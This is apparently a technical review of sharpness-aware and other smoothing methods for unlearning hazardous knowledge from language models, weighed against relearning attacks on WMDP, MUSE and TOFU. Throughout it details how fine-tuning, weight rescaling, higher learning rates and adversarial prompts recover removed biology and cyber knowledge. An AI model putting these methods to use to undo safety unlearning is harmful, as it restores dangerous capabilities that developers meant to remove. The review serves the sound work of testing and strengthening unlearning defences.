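Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced adaptive SAM in *ASAM*. It replaces the round ball with one that stretches in proportion to the size of each weight, so a change of 0.3 to a weight of 3 counts the same as a change of 0.1 to a weight of 1. The highest output within the radius is 1.15 for all three pairs. They proved that this maximum stays the same under any rescaling that leaves the loss unchanged. In their tests, the rank correlation between sharpness and the gap between training and test performance rose from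 0.17 with the round ball to 0.64 with the stretched one.

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) used adaptive SAM to unlearn images from a classifier, then retrained the classifier on the forget set for one epoch. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the classifier regained less accuracy than one unlearned without SAM, by 0.1 to 6.3 points. Because the baseline didn't use SAM at all, these results don't show whether adaptive SAM's stretched ball works better than standard SAM's round one.

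It isn't obvious that a sharpness measure should ignore rescaling of the weights, because fine-tuning itself depends on their scale. Suppose the attacker raises the product θ₁θ₂ with one step of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.05. The output goes from 1 to 1.10 if the weights are (1, 1), and from 1 to 1.46 if they are (3, 1/3). AdamW's first step at that rate moves each weight by 0.05, which takes the output to 1.10 and 1.17 respectively. Adaptive SAM gives the two models the same sharpness, though the second is easier to attack with either optimizer.

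The effect is large enough to matter in real models. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) studied two 6.9-billion-weight models, one trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology and one trained without that filter. Rescaling a model's weights without changing its outputs altered how fast gradient descent recovered performance on WMDP's biology questions, enough to reverse which model seemed more resistant. Neither model was unlearned with SAM, but the same problem applies to models that were, because an attacker can rescale published weights before fine-tuning, and a bound on the forget loss near the published weights is not a bound near the rescaled ones.

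The p = ∞ norm would fit an attacker who uses AdamW better than either version of Euclidean length. AdamW's first step on the forget set moves every weight by an amount equal to the learning rate, in the direction that helps the attacker. With GradDiff, this is exactly the one-step worst case for p = ∞ when ρ equals the learning rate. A ball of radius 0.0001 would contain roughly the first ten steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. But that ball also contains perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 8.5, and training against a Euclidean radius of 0.1 already seriously damaged retained knowledge. A defender would probably also have to limit the directions of the perturbations, for instance by simulating fine-tuning.

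### Can a small ball slow a larger attack?

The best argument for a small ball is that every attack starts at the unlearned weights. If the forget loss rises slowly around them, the attacker's early steps achieve little, and an attacker with few examples or little computing time may stop before reaching a steeper region. The ball therefore doesn't need to contain the whole attack, as long as training within it flattens the loss near the starting point. If the loss is smooth, the flat region may extend some way past the ball's boundary.

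How long the flat region delays the attacker depends on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent, halving the slope halves the length of the first step and cuts its effect on the loss to a quarter, so the attacker gains less and stays in the flat region longer. AdamW mostly cancels out the size of the gradient. Zhang and colleagues rely on this property when they note that reweighting their losses doesn't change the effective learning rate. With AdamW, halving the slope everywhere halves the effect of a step but not its length, so the attacker crosses the flat region just as quickly.

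The attacker can also raise the learning rate. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) doubt that flattening a loss is enough to resist fine-tuning, since a flatter loss allows larger stable steps. The objection is weaker if the loss stays sharp in other directions, because those directions still limit the learning rate.

In their relearning tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding SAM to NPO reduced recovery at a low learning rate but made little difference at a higher one. Both unlearned models started at about 28% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 510 steps raised accuracy to 50.6% with plain NPO and 45.6% with NPO plus SAM. At ten times that rate, both passed 60%, after an average of 40 steps for NPO and 43 for NPO plus SAM. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports similarly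 uneven results for other unlearning methods, where SAM sometimes reduced recovery slightly, often with a loss of utility.

Even the slower attack was large compared with the ball. If it used AdamW, a single full step at a learning rate of 0.000001 would have moved the 8 billion weights by about 0.09, nine times the radius of 0.01 that Fan and colleagues chose. Whatever slowed the attack therefore acted mostly outside that ball.

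## How much protection did the first experiments find?

In the first experiments with the min-max objective, SAM slowed relearning but did not stop it. Fan and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B with a radius of ρ = 0.01. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on a few forget-set texts and tested how many WMDP biology questions the models could answer again. Some attacks made a single pass over 20, 40 or 60 texts, and others made up to three passes over 20 texts. Each score is an average over five trials.

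### NPO with and without SAM

Before any attack, plain NPO had an unlearning effectiveness of 0.74, which means it answered 26% of four-option questions correctly, just above the 25% expected from guessing. Łucki and colleagues measured the original Zephyr-7B's accuracy at 64.4%, so an effectiveness of about 0.36 after an attack means that the attack has completely undone the unlearning.

| Attack | NPO | NPO with SAM | Gain from SAM |
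|---|---|---|---|
| 20 texts, one pass | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 40 texts, one pass | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 60 texts, one pass | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 20 texts, three passes | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.22 |

Plain NPO had lost over 90% of its effect after 40 texts. With SAM, measured from the same 0.74, about 90% of the effect remained after 20 texts, 38% after 40 and a quarter after 60.

By the same scores, an attacker needed between one and a half and two times as much data against NPO with SAM as against plain NPO. Plain NPO fell to 0.57 after 20 texts, and NPO with SAM fell to 0.57 after about 33, assuming scores change linearly between the measured points. Lowering effectiveness to 0.45 took about 33 texts against plain NPO and 60 against NPO with SAM, a small difference in practice because someone who can collect 33 research papers can usually collect 60.

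The attacks in the last two rows of the table both train on 60 passages in total. Plain NPO ended at 0.37 either way, close to the original model's level. With SAM, 60 different passages brought effectiveness down to 0.45, but three passes over the same 20 brought it down only to 0.59. If the batch sizes were equal, both attacks made the same number of weight updates, so the length of the attack can't explain the difference. More likely, a model trained repeatedly on the same 20 passages increasingly learns those passages, while new ones keep restoring its knowledge of other parts of the subject. SAM therefore helps most against an attacker who reuses a small amount of data.

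### GradDiff and RMU

SAM helped GradDiff more than NPO, and it hardly helped RMU at all:

| Effectiveness after 20 texts | Without SAM | With SAM | Gain from SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

The attack brought the GradDiff model's accuracy back up to 55% without SAM and 35% with it. The RMU model's accuracy recovered to 61% without SAM and 58% with it, so even with SAM it came close to the original model's 64.4%.

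WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so each accuracy score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. RMU's gain of three points could be partly chance, but the other two gains are far too large to be explained by sampling error.

SAM helped GradDiff most and RMU least, which matches how closely each method's simulated attacker resembles real fine-tuning. This order would be expected if SAM works by preparing the model for the attack. The evidence is modest, though, because three methods would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and GradDiff without SAM had more room to improve than NPO did.

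### What can an attack with 60 texts establish?

A short attack can show that a defence is weak. Plain NPO failed against an attack using 40 texts, and a longer experiment could not change that. If a defence survives a short attack, we learn only that breaking it takes more effort than that attack used. The attacks in these experiments were short, with at most 20 weight updates in a single pass over 20 texts and at most 60 in the longest attacks on WMDP.

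These attacks were also not especially strong for their length. Łucki and colleagues brought their NPO model back to 47.4% accuracy with five forget-set examples, while Fan and colleagues used 20 examples and brought theirs back to only 43%. The two groups trained separate models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a more determined attacker could have recovered more accuracy with the same texts. A real attacker would try several learning rates and keep the best result.

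Effectiveness with SAM was still falling at 60 texts, and its lead over plain NPO had shrunk from 0.13 to 0.08. Some of that narrowing was unavoidable because plain NPO had almost no effectiveness left to lose, but the SAM model also lost 0.25 between 20 and 60 texts. Fan and colleagues' own figures therefore show that SAM delayed relearning, although they wrote in a summary for general readers that their approach "stops relearning".

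A delay is still useful when fine-tuning includes only a few hazardous texts. A customer who fine-tunes a model for ordinary work might include some by accident, and a company that screens uploads to its fine-tuning service might let a few through. In both cases 20 texts is a realistic amount, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train on as many as they want.

### Four other ways to smooth the forget loss

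SAM flattens the forget loss by searching for a bad perturbation. Fan and colleagues also tried four methods that aim to smooth the loss in other ways, each combined with NPO. *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a set of slides by co-author Liu, lists the same four.

| Method | What replaces the ordinary forget loss or weights |
|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | the average of ℓ_f(θ + δ) over random δ, where each weight's change has mean 0 and standard deviation σ |
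| Gradient penalty | ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖₂ |
| Curvature regularisation | ℓ_f(θ) + γ‖∇ℓ_f(θ + μv) − ∇ℓ_f(θ)‖₂, with v = ∇ℓ_f(θ)/‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖₂ |
| Weight averaging | the running average of the weights, θ̄_t = [(t − 1)θ̄_(t−1) + θ_t]/t after step t |

The constants σ, ρ, γ and μ are positive and set the strength of each method.

The gradient penalty is the closest to SAM, since SAM's forget term is approximately the same expression. Both methods give identical updates in the two-weight model because its curvature is constant. In a real network, their updates differ only because of higher-order terms and the details of the computation.

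Curvature regularisation takes a trial step of length μ uphill and measures how much the gradient changes. For small μ the penalty is about γμ‖Hv‖, so it directly targets the quantity that SAM's update rule doesn't reliably reduce. But it ignores slope. If the forget loss rises steeply at a constant rate, the gradient doesn't change and the penalty is zero, even though the attacker's first step recovers a lot of the forgotten knowledge.

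Weight averaging trains the model as usual, without perturbing the weights, and keeps an average of the weights reached during training. If those weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, their average lies nearer the middle, where the loss is often flatter. If averaging begins too soon, it includes weights from when the model had unlearned less, which weakens the unlearning.

Randomised smoothing is the most informative of the four, because it perturbs the weights as SAM does but doesn't look for the worst direction. Fan and colleagues approximated the average with three random draws per step. For small σ,

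average of ℓ_f(θ + δ) ≈ ℓ_f(θ) + ½σ² tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures along all the weights. The slope drops out, because a random change is as likely to go downhill as uphill. Only the curvature remains.

At the start of the worked example, the worst perturbation of length 0.1 raises the forget loss by 0.352. Random perturbations of the same typical length raise it by 0.028 on average. In that model tr(H) is also the same everywhere, so training with randomised smoothing would end at the same weights as ordinary unlearning and add no protection. Smoothing can help only where curvature varies with the weights, as it does in real networks.

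The difference between worst-case and random perturbations grows with the number of weights. In a model with 7.2 billion weights, a random perturbation is almost perpendicular to the gradient, with typically only about 1/85,000 of its length along it. Random perturbations can therefore be much longer without doing harm. If σ is 0.00001, their typical length is 0.85, or 85 times Fan and colleagues' radius. Randomised smoothing tests weights further from the unlearned weights than SAM does, but mostly in directions that no attacker would choose.

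Even so, all four methods made NPO more resistant to relearning in Fan and colleagues' tests on both WMDP and MUSE, so a developer can evidently get some protection without simulating an attacker. This weakens the case that SAM works because of the worst-case search itself, and supports the broader view, also presented in Liu's slides, that a smoother forget loss is what helps.

The first experiments don't establish that random perturbations are as good as worst-case ones. Each method has its own strength setting, and there is no natural conversion between σ and ρ, so a ranking based on one setting per method would partly reflect how well the researchers tuned each one. A fair comparison would vary the strength of every method and measure relearning at equal utility.

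The methods also differ in how much compute and memory they need. SAM requires two forget gradients per training step, and randomised smoothing with three draws requires three. Weight averaging requires only the usual one, plus memory for a second copy of the weights. If it protected nearly as well as SAM at equal utility, it would be the obvious first choice.

### Copyrighted text

On MUSE, Fan and colleagues tested models with seven billion weights that had memorised news articles or the Harry Potter novels. SAM helped less on the novels than on WMDP. It reduced verbatim memorisation after relearning from 67.5 to 58.4, a drop of only about 13%, and the attack still recovered more than half of the memorised text.

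A later comparison by Yan and colleagues on the same books supports an effect of about this size. After 100 steps of their weaker attack, adding SAM lowered verbatim memorisation by 11% but didn't lower the score for knowledge of the books.

The strength of Fan and colleagues' attack on MUSE is uncertain because the text of their paper and a figure caption give different numbers of relearning samples. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between methods if they all faced the same attack, but it prevents comparison with attacks in other studies.

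MUSE also reveals less about what the weights still contain, because the attack trains on the same novels that the test asks the model to continue. This is less of a problem on WMDP, because a model can't learn the answers to most of the 1,273 questions from twenty papers.

### Unrelated data

Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned the unlearned WMDP models on AG News (news stories), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SST-2 (film reviews), which are all unrelated to biology. The smoothed models again retained more of the unlearning than the models trained with plain NPO.

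A customer may fine-tune a model for an ordinary task without trying to undo the unlearning. A developer would want forgetting to survive this even if there were no attackers. SAM's training never simulates this kind of fine-tuning, because its perturbation always comes from the forget set. Any protection must come from the forget loss being flatter in other directions too.

This test gets harder as the harmless data get closer to the forgotten data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that had unlearned particular training images. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised accuracy on the forgotten images from about 50% to nearly 100%. Those retain images belong to the same task as the forgotten ones, whereas film reviews have almost nothing to do with pathogens. General biology is in between, and ten general biology texts were enough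 for Łucki and colleagues to restore two-thirds of what NPO had removed. Resistance to fine-tuning on film reviews is therefore a much weaker result than resistance to fine-tuning on a biology textbook would be.

### Adversarial prompts

Smoothing the forget loss also gave some protection against jailbreaks, although these leave the weights alone. The two kinds of attack are related. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix M. If a prompt changes x by Δx, the output changes by MΔx. A change to the weights can do the same thing to that input:

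ΔM = (MΔx)xᵀ / ‖x‖², which has size ‖MΔx‖ / ‖x‖

A model that withstands every weight change up to a certain size therefore also withstands some changes to the inputs of its layers.

At Fan and colleagues' radius of ρ = 0.01, this argument applies only when the prompt shifts the layer's output by at most 1% of the length of x, and an adversarial prompt can shift it far more. The perturbation in the min-max objective also has to raise the average loss over the whole forget set, while a prompt has to succeed on just one question. The objective therefore doesn't guarantee the gain against jailbreaks that the experiments measured.

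### Removing hallucinations from models that read images

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, from 2026, applies the method to models that describe images. These models often hallucinate objects that aren't in the image, and the forget set consists of phrases about such objects. To find these phrases, the researchers used CLIP, a model that compares images and text, to score how well each phrase matched the image, and took those with low scores.

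Their method, SARE, has the same structure as Fan and colleagues' objective:

min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖₂ ≤ ρ of λ₁L_neg(θ + ε) ] + L_pos(θ) + λ₂L_sent(θ)

L_neg is the usual training loss on the hallucinated phrases with its sign flipped, as in GradDiff. L_pos preserves correct descriptions of objects, and L_sent preserves fluent sentences.

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* compares SARE with EFUF, an earlier unlearning method that uses the same kinds of data without a perturbation. The relearning attack fine-tuned each model on 60, 100 or 140 of the original hallucinated examples. A second attack used LoRA to fine-tune on about 10,000 samples from the original training data. LoRA saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the existing weights fixed. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object.

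| Captions with a hallucinated object, % | LLaVA, EFUF | LLaVA, SARE | mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | mPLUG-Owl, SARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.4 | 49.4 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| After unlearning | 41.8 | 34.4 | 43.6 | 37.3 |
| After relearning on 60 examples | 45.8 | 34.6 | 50.5 | 42.3 |
| After relearning on 100 examples | 46.5 | 35.4 | 55.2 | 44.9 |
| After relearning on 140 examples | 48.9 | 34.6 | 59.1 | 45.8 |
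| After LoRA fine-tuning | 48.2 | 37.9 | 58.6 | 47.2 |

On LLaVA, an attack using 140 examples undid 93% of EFUF's improvement and almost none of SARE's. On mPLUG-Owl, the attack undid 60% of EFUF's improvement and 26% of SARE's. People who checked 100 captions from each model found a similar pattern. On LLaVA, the attack raised the number of captions with a hallucination from 24 to 29 for the EFUF model and left it at 21 for the SARE model.

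The LLaVA result is the strongest in this group of experiments, and the size of the ball may be one reason. The team used ρ = 0.05 and trained only the layers that convert image features into the language model's input, which hold about 21 million weights. At the team's learning rate of 0.00001, a full AdamW step in those layers has a length of about 0.046, which just fits inside the ball. SARE's simulated attack was therefore about as long as one real step, if the attacker changed the same layers at the same rate. On Zephyr-7B, a step at that learning rate would be 85 times the radius used for that model. Training fewer weights also reduces the compute needed for the extra gradient, and SARE took only 7% longer per step than EFUF.

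It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the perturbation. The SARE model already hallucinated less than the EFUF model before the attack. The team tested its method with some of the loss terms removed, but did not test the full method without the perturbation. Relearning also means something different here, because fine-tuning on captions that describe absent objects teaches a model to do the same, whether or not that tendency was still in its weights.

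SARE also withstood a leading prompt better than EFUF. When the team asked for a systematic list of every identifiable object, the share of LLaVA's captions containing hallucinations rose from 41.8% to 50.5% after EFUF and from 34.4% to 39.9% after SARE. An ordinary user might make this request, and it is far milder than a jailbreak optimised against the model.

SARE also works only in a narrow range of settings. The team varied the radius on LLaVA without any relearning attack. They also recorded the model's score on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. The original model scores 85.3.

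| ρ | Captions with a hallucinated object, % | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44.0 | 70.0 |
| 0.05 | 29.1 | 85.9 |
| 0.10 | 29.5 | 70.6 |
| 0.15 | 50.2 | 89.2 |

At a radius of 0.15, the model hallucinated as much as before unlearning. The team attributes this to the perturbation moving the weights too far from a good solution for the outer step to recover. But the POPE score falls, rises, falls and rises again as the radius grows, which looks more like unstable training than a steady trade-off. Raising the forget weight λ₁ from 0.3 to 0.4 also brought hallucinations back to 50.4%, although a higher weight should reduce them. The chosen settings gave a hallucination rate of 29.1% in this sweep and 34.4% in the main comparison. That 5.3-point gap is close in size to the 7.4 points that separated SARE from EFUF before the attack.

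## Does the protection survive longer attacks, and what explains the failures?

The first experiments used at most 60 texts. A longer attack needs more data, which makes it harder to tell whether a model has recovered its old knowledge or learned the answers from that data. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that distinguishes the two.

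### Hidden or removed?

They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the final weights would look the same, apart from chance variation in training, in a world where the answer was 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero, so the weights are no help in guessing it. Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack called retraining on T (RTT):

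1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that knowing all but one of them doesn't help anyone guess the last.
2. Split them at random into two sets, T and V.
3. Unlearn both sets.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T alone.
5. Test it on V.

The attack data, T, contain nothing about V, so any answers about V that the model recovers must come from its weights. Fine-tuning on T can bring them back because one unlearning run suppressed both sets. If that run taught the model to avoid the subject in general, undoing this for T also undoes it for V.

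Deeb and Roger checked the independence of one dataset, which consists of randomly invented birthdays, using a model that had never seen any of them. After training on T, the model correctly answered at most 31.2% of the questions on V, not far above guessing.

They then applied RTT to versions of Llama 3 8B unlearned with GradDiff, with RMU, and by training on wrong answers. T held 628 facts and V held 157. The facts were dates of historical events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions from which they removed overlapping items. They divided each unlearned model's accuracy on V by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning, because practice with the question format also helps the original model. For knowledge from the model's main training, the ratio was at least 88% whenever unlearning had reduced retained accuracy by no more than 5%.

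Even when RMU was aggressive enough to cut retained accuracy to 25%, RTT still recovered most of the historical dates. The retain loss therefore can't be the only reason the knowledge survives.

The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in an extra round of fine-tuning. RTT recovered less than 35% after GradDiff or training on wrong answers, though RMU still failed. Knowledge that a model learns by fine-tuning may be easier to remove. This is a reason for caution about TOFU, because a model also learns its fictional authors by fine-tuning.

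RTT can prove that knowledge is still present, but not that it is gone. Deeb and Roger tested RTT on a hard case in which they stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and unlearned them using only the second half. The attack raised accuracy from 35% to 83%. But they expect RTT to fail if unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering the facts in T would then not help recover those in V.

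### SAM against up to 100 passes of relearning

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* applies RTT to Llama-3.1-8B models unlearned with and without SAM. The forget set covered 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions from WMDP, each with three short sentences stating the facts behind it. The attacker fine-tuned each model on 80% of the set for up to 100 passes, and the team recorded the highest accuracy on the remaining 20%, averaged over windows of ten passes. Accuracy here is the average probability the model gives to the correct option.

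Besides NPO and RMU, the team tested MLP Breaking, a loss that acts on the MLPs, the parts of each layer thought to store many facts:

ℓ_f(θ) = average over forget-set tokens of max(0, h·h₀ / ‖h₀‖²)

where h is the MLP's current output and h₀ is its output in the original model. The loss reaches zero when the two are at right angles. Some versions also used collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), a way of filtering gradients that Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang introduced in 2025. Each cell of the table gives accuracy before and after the attack.

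| Accuracy, % | Cyber | Cyber, with SAM | Biology | Biology, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
| NPO | 23.9 → 57.1 | 27.7 → 57.7 | 25.9 → 66.7 | 29.2 → 61.9 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 28.3 → 53.5 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 27.2 → 49.0 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 25.6 → 47.4 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 21.8 → 48.5 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 24.7 → 49.2 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 24.2 → 33.0 |
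| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 26.2 → 28.5 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 25.9 → 31.4 |

For NPO, the longer attack removed almost all the protection that SAM had given against short attacks. On cybersecurity, it restored all of the original accuracy with or without SAM. On biology, it restored about 94% of the accuracy that NPO with SAM had removed. The SAM versions started a few points higher, but this can't explain the result, because the versions with and without SAM both ended close to the original model's accuracy.

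Small differences in the table mean little. If the team used a single split, the held-out part has about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, so one question is worth 2.4 points in cybersecurity and 3.4 in biology. SAM improved NPO's biology result by 4.8 points, which would be fewer than two questions.

SAM helped MLP Breaking more, perhaps because SAM's simulated attacker is more realistic there. The MLP Breaking loss rises as the output turns back towards the original, so the worst-case perturbation restores the original representation. With RMU, the worst-case perturbation doesn't have to restore anything, which fits SAM's weak results with RMU in the first experiments. But this difference doesn't explain why SAM failed with NPO.

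One of the better results, the 47.4 for MLP Breaking with SAM on cybersecurity, is also uncertain because it may belong to a third dataset, of historical dates. All the figures for this method are identical on the two datasets, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

The models also differed in how much unlearning had damaged them. The original model scored 65.1 on MMLU. After biology unlearning, NPO scored 51.9 and NPO with SAM scored 53.4, so both had lost a great deal of general ability, and the knowledge still came back. After cybersecurity unlearning, their MMLU scores were about equal, but plain NPO had raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 58% and NPO with SAM by only 10%. The team stopped each method at its own threshold for this loss, so the NPO with SAM model may have been unlearned less intensively.

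The combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and SAM did best on cybersecurity, where accuracy reached only 28.5% after the attack, with an MMLU score of 65.3. But on biology, adding SAM to MLP Breaking and CIR made the result slightly worse. Adding SAM to RMU and CIR on biology lowered the final accuracy by 14.6 points, but MMLU also fell from 63.7 to 57.2.

Across the 12 pairings of dataset and base method where the team tried both additions, SAM gave the lower accuracy after the attack in six, and the team's own method, Minor Component Unlearning, did in the other six. These results are closer than the team suggests when it concludes that its method is more reliable. SAM failed mostly with NPO and gradient ascent. Minor Component Unlearning can't be combined with either, because it needs a loss on representations.

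### Why some changes come back first

The team's explanation starts with how a model's representations vary. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of representations varies most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. Here v_k is the kth direction and σ_k² is the variance along it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first few directions account for nearly all the variance across the forget set. The team calls these the dominant components and the rest the minor components.

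Unlearning mostly changed the representations along the dominant components. To see which changes the attack undid, the team measured a recovery ratio for each direction:

recovery_k = (h_u − h_r)·v_k / (h_u − h_o)·v_k

where h_o, h_u and h_r are a representation in the original, unlearned and relearned models. A ratio of 1 means that relearning completely reversed the change along that direction, and 0 means that it left the change alone. The ratio was often above 90% for dominant components and much lower for minor ones. The pattern held for every loss the team tried and for LoRA as well as full fine-tuning.

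Their theory predicts that after T relearning steps

recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where c is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the attacker has reversed 90% of the change along the first, the formula gives only 2.3% along the second. Unlearning puts most of its effect where an attacker can undo it fastest.

By this formula, minor components also recover, given 100 times as many steps. But the team argues that they might not, because small-variance directions mostly encode what is peculiar to each text. Gradients from different texts in T therefore point in unrelated ways and largely cancel, and what remains contains little information about how to restore the representations of V.

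The derivation rests on a linearisation. It replaces the network by its first-order approximation around the original weights,

h_θ(x) ≈ h_o(x) + J(x)Δθ

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the representation with respect to the weights. It then assumes that a training step on any text shifts the representation of every other text in the same way. If that held for all text, unlearning could not treat hazardous and ordinary text differently, so the assumption is at best a rough guide. There is also a gap in the proof. It estimates how large the relearning gradient typically is along each direction, but this doesn't establish that the gradient points back towards the original representation. The exponential formula needs both.

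The team found the same concentration in dominant components when it added CIR, yet CIR cut MLP Breaking's accuracy after the attack from 55.8% to 37.2%. That concentration therefore can't by itself determine how much knowledge comes back.

### Recovery speed and curvature

An appendix to the same paper gives a simpler account, in terms of curvature. Treat the attacker's loss as a bowl with its lowest point at the original weights, and write e_i for how far unlearning has moved the weights along an axis with curvature λ_i. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies e_i by 1 − ηλ_i, so after T steps

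share of the change reversed = 1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^T ≈ 1 − exp(−ηλ_i T)

This has the same form as the formula for representations, with curvature in place of variance. With a learning rate of 0.05, ten steps reverse 99.9% of the change along an axis with curvature 10 and 40% along an axis with curvature 1.

Here flatness causes resistance to relearning, but only if the attacker's loss is flat in the directions in which unlearning moved the weights. A model with low average curvature could still relearn quickly if unlearning had moved its weights in a steep direction.

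The bowl also suggests that SAM should favour forgetting along flat axes, where recovery is slow, because it roughly penalises the slope. When GradDiff raises the attacker's loss by r along an axis with curvature λ, it leaves a slope of √(2rλ). Raising the loss by 1 gives a slope of 4.5 along the steep axis and 1.4 along the flat one. The weights have to move further along the flat axis, 1.41 instead of 0.45. In this picture, SAM is weak against long attacks because they give the attacker time to complete the slow recovery.

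Reducing every curvature of the loss by the same factor would not slow an attacker who can choose the learning rate η. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent is stable only when η is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. If a defender halves every curvature, the attacker can double η and recover exactly as fast. With η tuned this way, recovery speed depends only on the ratio between the curvatures, which makes precise the objection by Rosati and colleagues that a flatter loss permits larger steps. AdamW weakens even the protection that uneven curvature provides, because it takes relatively larger steps along weights with small gradients.

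### CIR and Minor Component Unlearning

CIR keeps unlearning away from the steep directions by filtering each update. Consider a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W. If g is the gradient of the unlearning loss with respect to the layer's output, the ordinary update is proportional to g aᵀ. CIR removes the leading principal directions from both vectors first:

ΔW = −η (P_g g)(P_a a)ᵀ

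where P_g and P_a are the projections that do this. Under a standard approximation, the curvature of the attacker's loss along a pattern of weight changes is α × β, where α measures how strongly the layer's inputs vary along the corresponding direction and β does the same for the gradients at its output. If the leading value of each is 100 times the next one, removing both reduces the largest remaining curvature by a factor of 10,000.

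This argument assumes that the directions CIR removes match the leading directions in the attacker's data. They should match fairly well in RTT, where the attacker trains on part of the forget set, but other data could have different leading directions.

With MLP Breaking, CIR reduced accuracy after the attack by 19 points on cybersecurity and 29 on biology, far more than SAM did, and the models' MMLU scores rose. With RMU, CIR improved resistance by only 2 to 4 points but restored most of the lost utility. The MLP Breaking results are good evidence that the location of a weight change matters more than flattening the forget loss at random.

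Minor Component Unlearning changes the loss instead of the update. Before computing RMU's or MLP Breaking's loss, it removes the average representation and the top K − 1 principal components:

P(h) = h − Σ (h·v_k) v_k, summed over the K removed directions

The loss then depends only on what remains, so changing the dominant components does little to reduce it. On its own, the method had little effect. On cybersecurity, accuracy after the attack went from 54.6% to 53.9% with RMU and from 55.8% to 52.0% with MLP Breaking. Added to MLP Breaking with CIR, it lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 37.2% to 31.6% and biology accuracy from 29.7% to 26.4%. When the compared models had almost equal accuracy before the attack, the reductions were similar, from 38.9% to 32.6% and from 29.6% to 25.4%.

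The best evidence for the explanation is that, on cybersecurity, only removing the dominant components helped. Removing 32 middle-ranking components or 32 random directions instead left accuracy after the attack at 36.9% or 37.6%, about the same as without any removal. The effect is only about two held-out questions, but Gemma and Qwen models show an effect in the same direction. The method can also be fragile. On biology, accuracy after the attack rose to 35.4% when the team left the average representation in, and to 36.7% with K = 2, both worse than not using the method.

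Low accuracy after RTT would not show that these methods removed the knowledge. If minor components encode what is specific to each text, a method that works through them may hide every fact separately, and Deeb and Roger expect their attack to miss facts hidden this way. The curvature argument for CIR also predicts slow recovery rather than removal, so a longer attack, or one with a higher learning rate, might still succeed.

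### Does it matter which weights change?

*Distance Is Not Enough*, from August 2026, locates the changes in individual weights. Its forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) is a score for predicting how well an unlearned model will resist relearning, without running an attack. For each weight W_ij in the original model, it compares the typical size of the weight's input on forget data, x_j^f, with its size on retain data, x_j^r:

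F_ij = |W_ij| x_j^f / x_j^r
R_ij = |W_ij| x_j^r / x_j^f

with a tiny constant added to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. F is large for weights that matter mostly for the forget set, and R for those that matter mostly for the retain set. If D holds the square of each weight's change during unlearning,

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two long lists of numbers. A high score means that unlearning mostly changed weights used for the forget set and spared those used for the retain set.

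The reasoning again relies on curvature. When a weight's input is near zero on the attacker's data, the attacker's loss is almost flat in that weight, so fine-tuning barely changes it. This protection is weaker against an attacker who also has forget data.

Across 30 unlearned models on TOFU, FRAG's rank correlation with recovery was −0.78 when the attacker had both kinds of data, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the models made with the paper's own pruning method, which selects weights by similar scores, FRAG's correlation was still −0.74.

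However, the correlation says little about the methods that SAM is usually combined with. For the 1-billion-weight model, averaged over forget sets of different sizes, the results were:

| Method | FRAG | Rise in extraction score after the attack | Utility before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.000 | 0.205 | 0.487 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.002 | 0.315 | 0.199 |
| GradDiff | 0.003 | 0.318 | 0.498 |
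| RMU | 0.004 | 0.637 | 0.561 |
| Selective pruning | 0.393 | 0.113 | 0.486 |
| The paper's pruning method | 3.020 | 0.102 | 0.494 |

A difference between two such cosines can't exceed 1, so the paper must have rescaled the scores, which doesn't affect their order. Among the four methods that change nearly all weights, a higher FRAG went with more recovery, the opposite of the prediction. The two pruning methods differed nearly eightfold in FRAG but had almost the same recovery at similar utility. FRAG mainly separates pruning from other methods, and the team says it ranks the others only coarsely.

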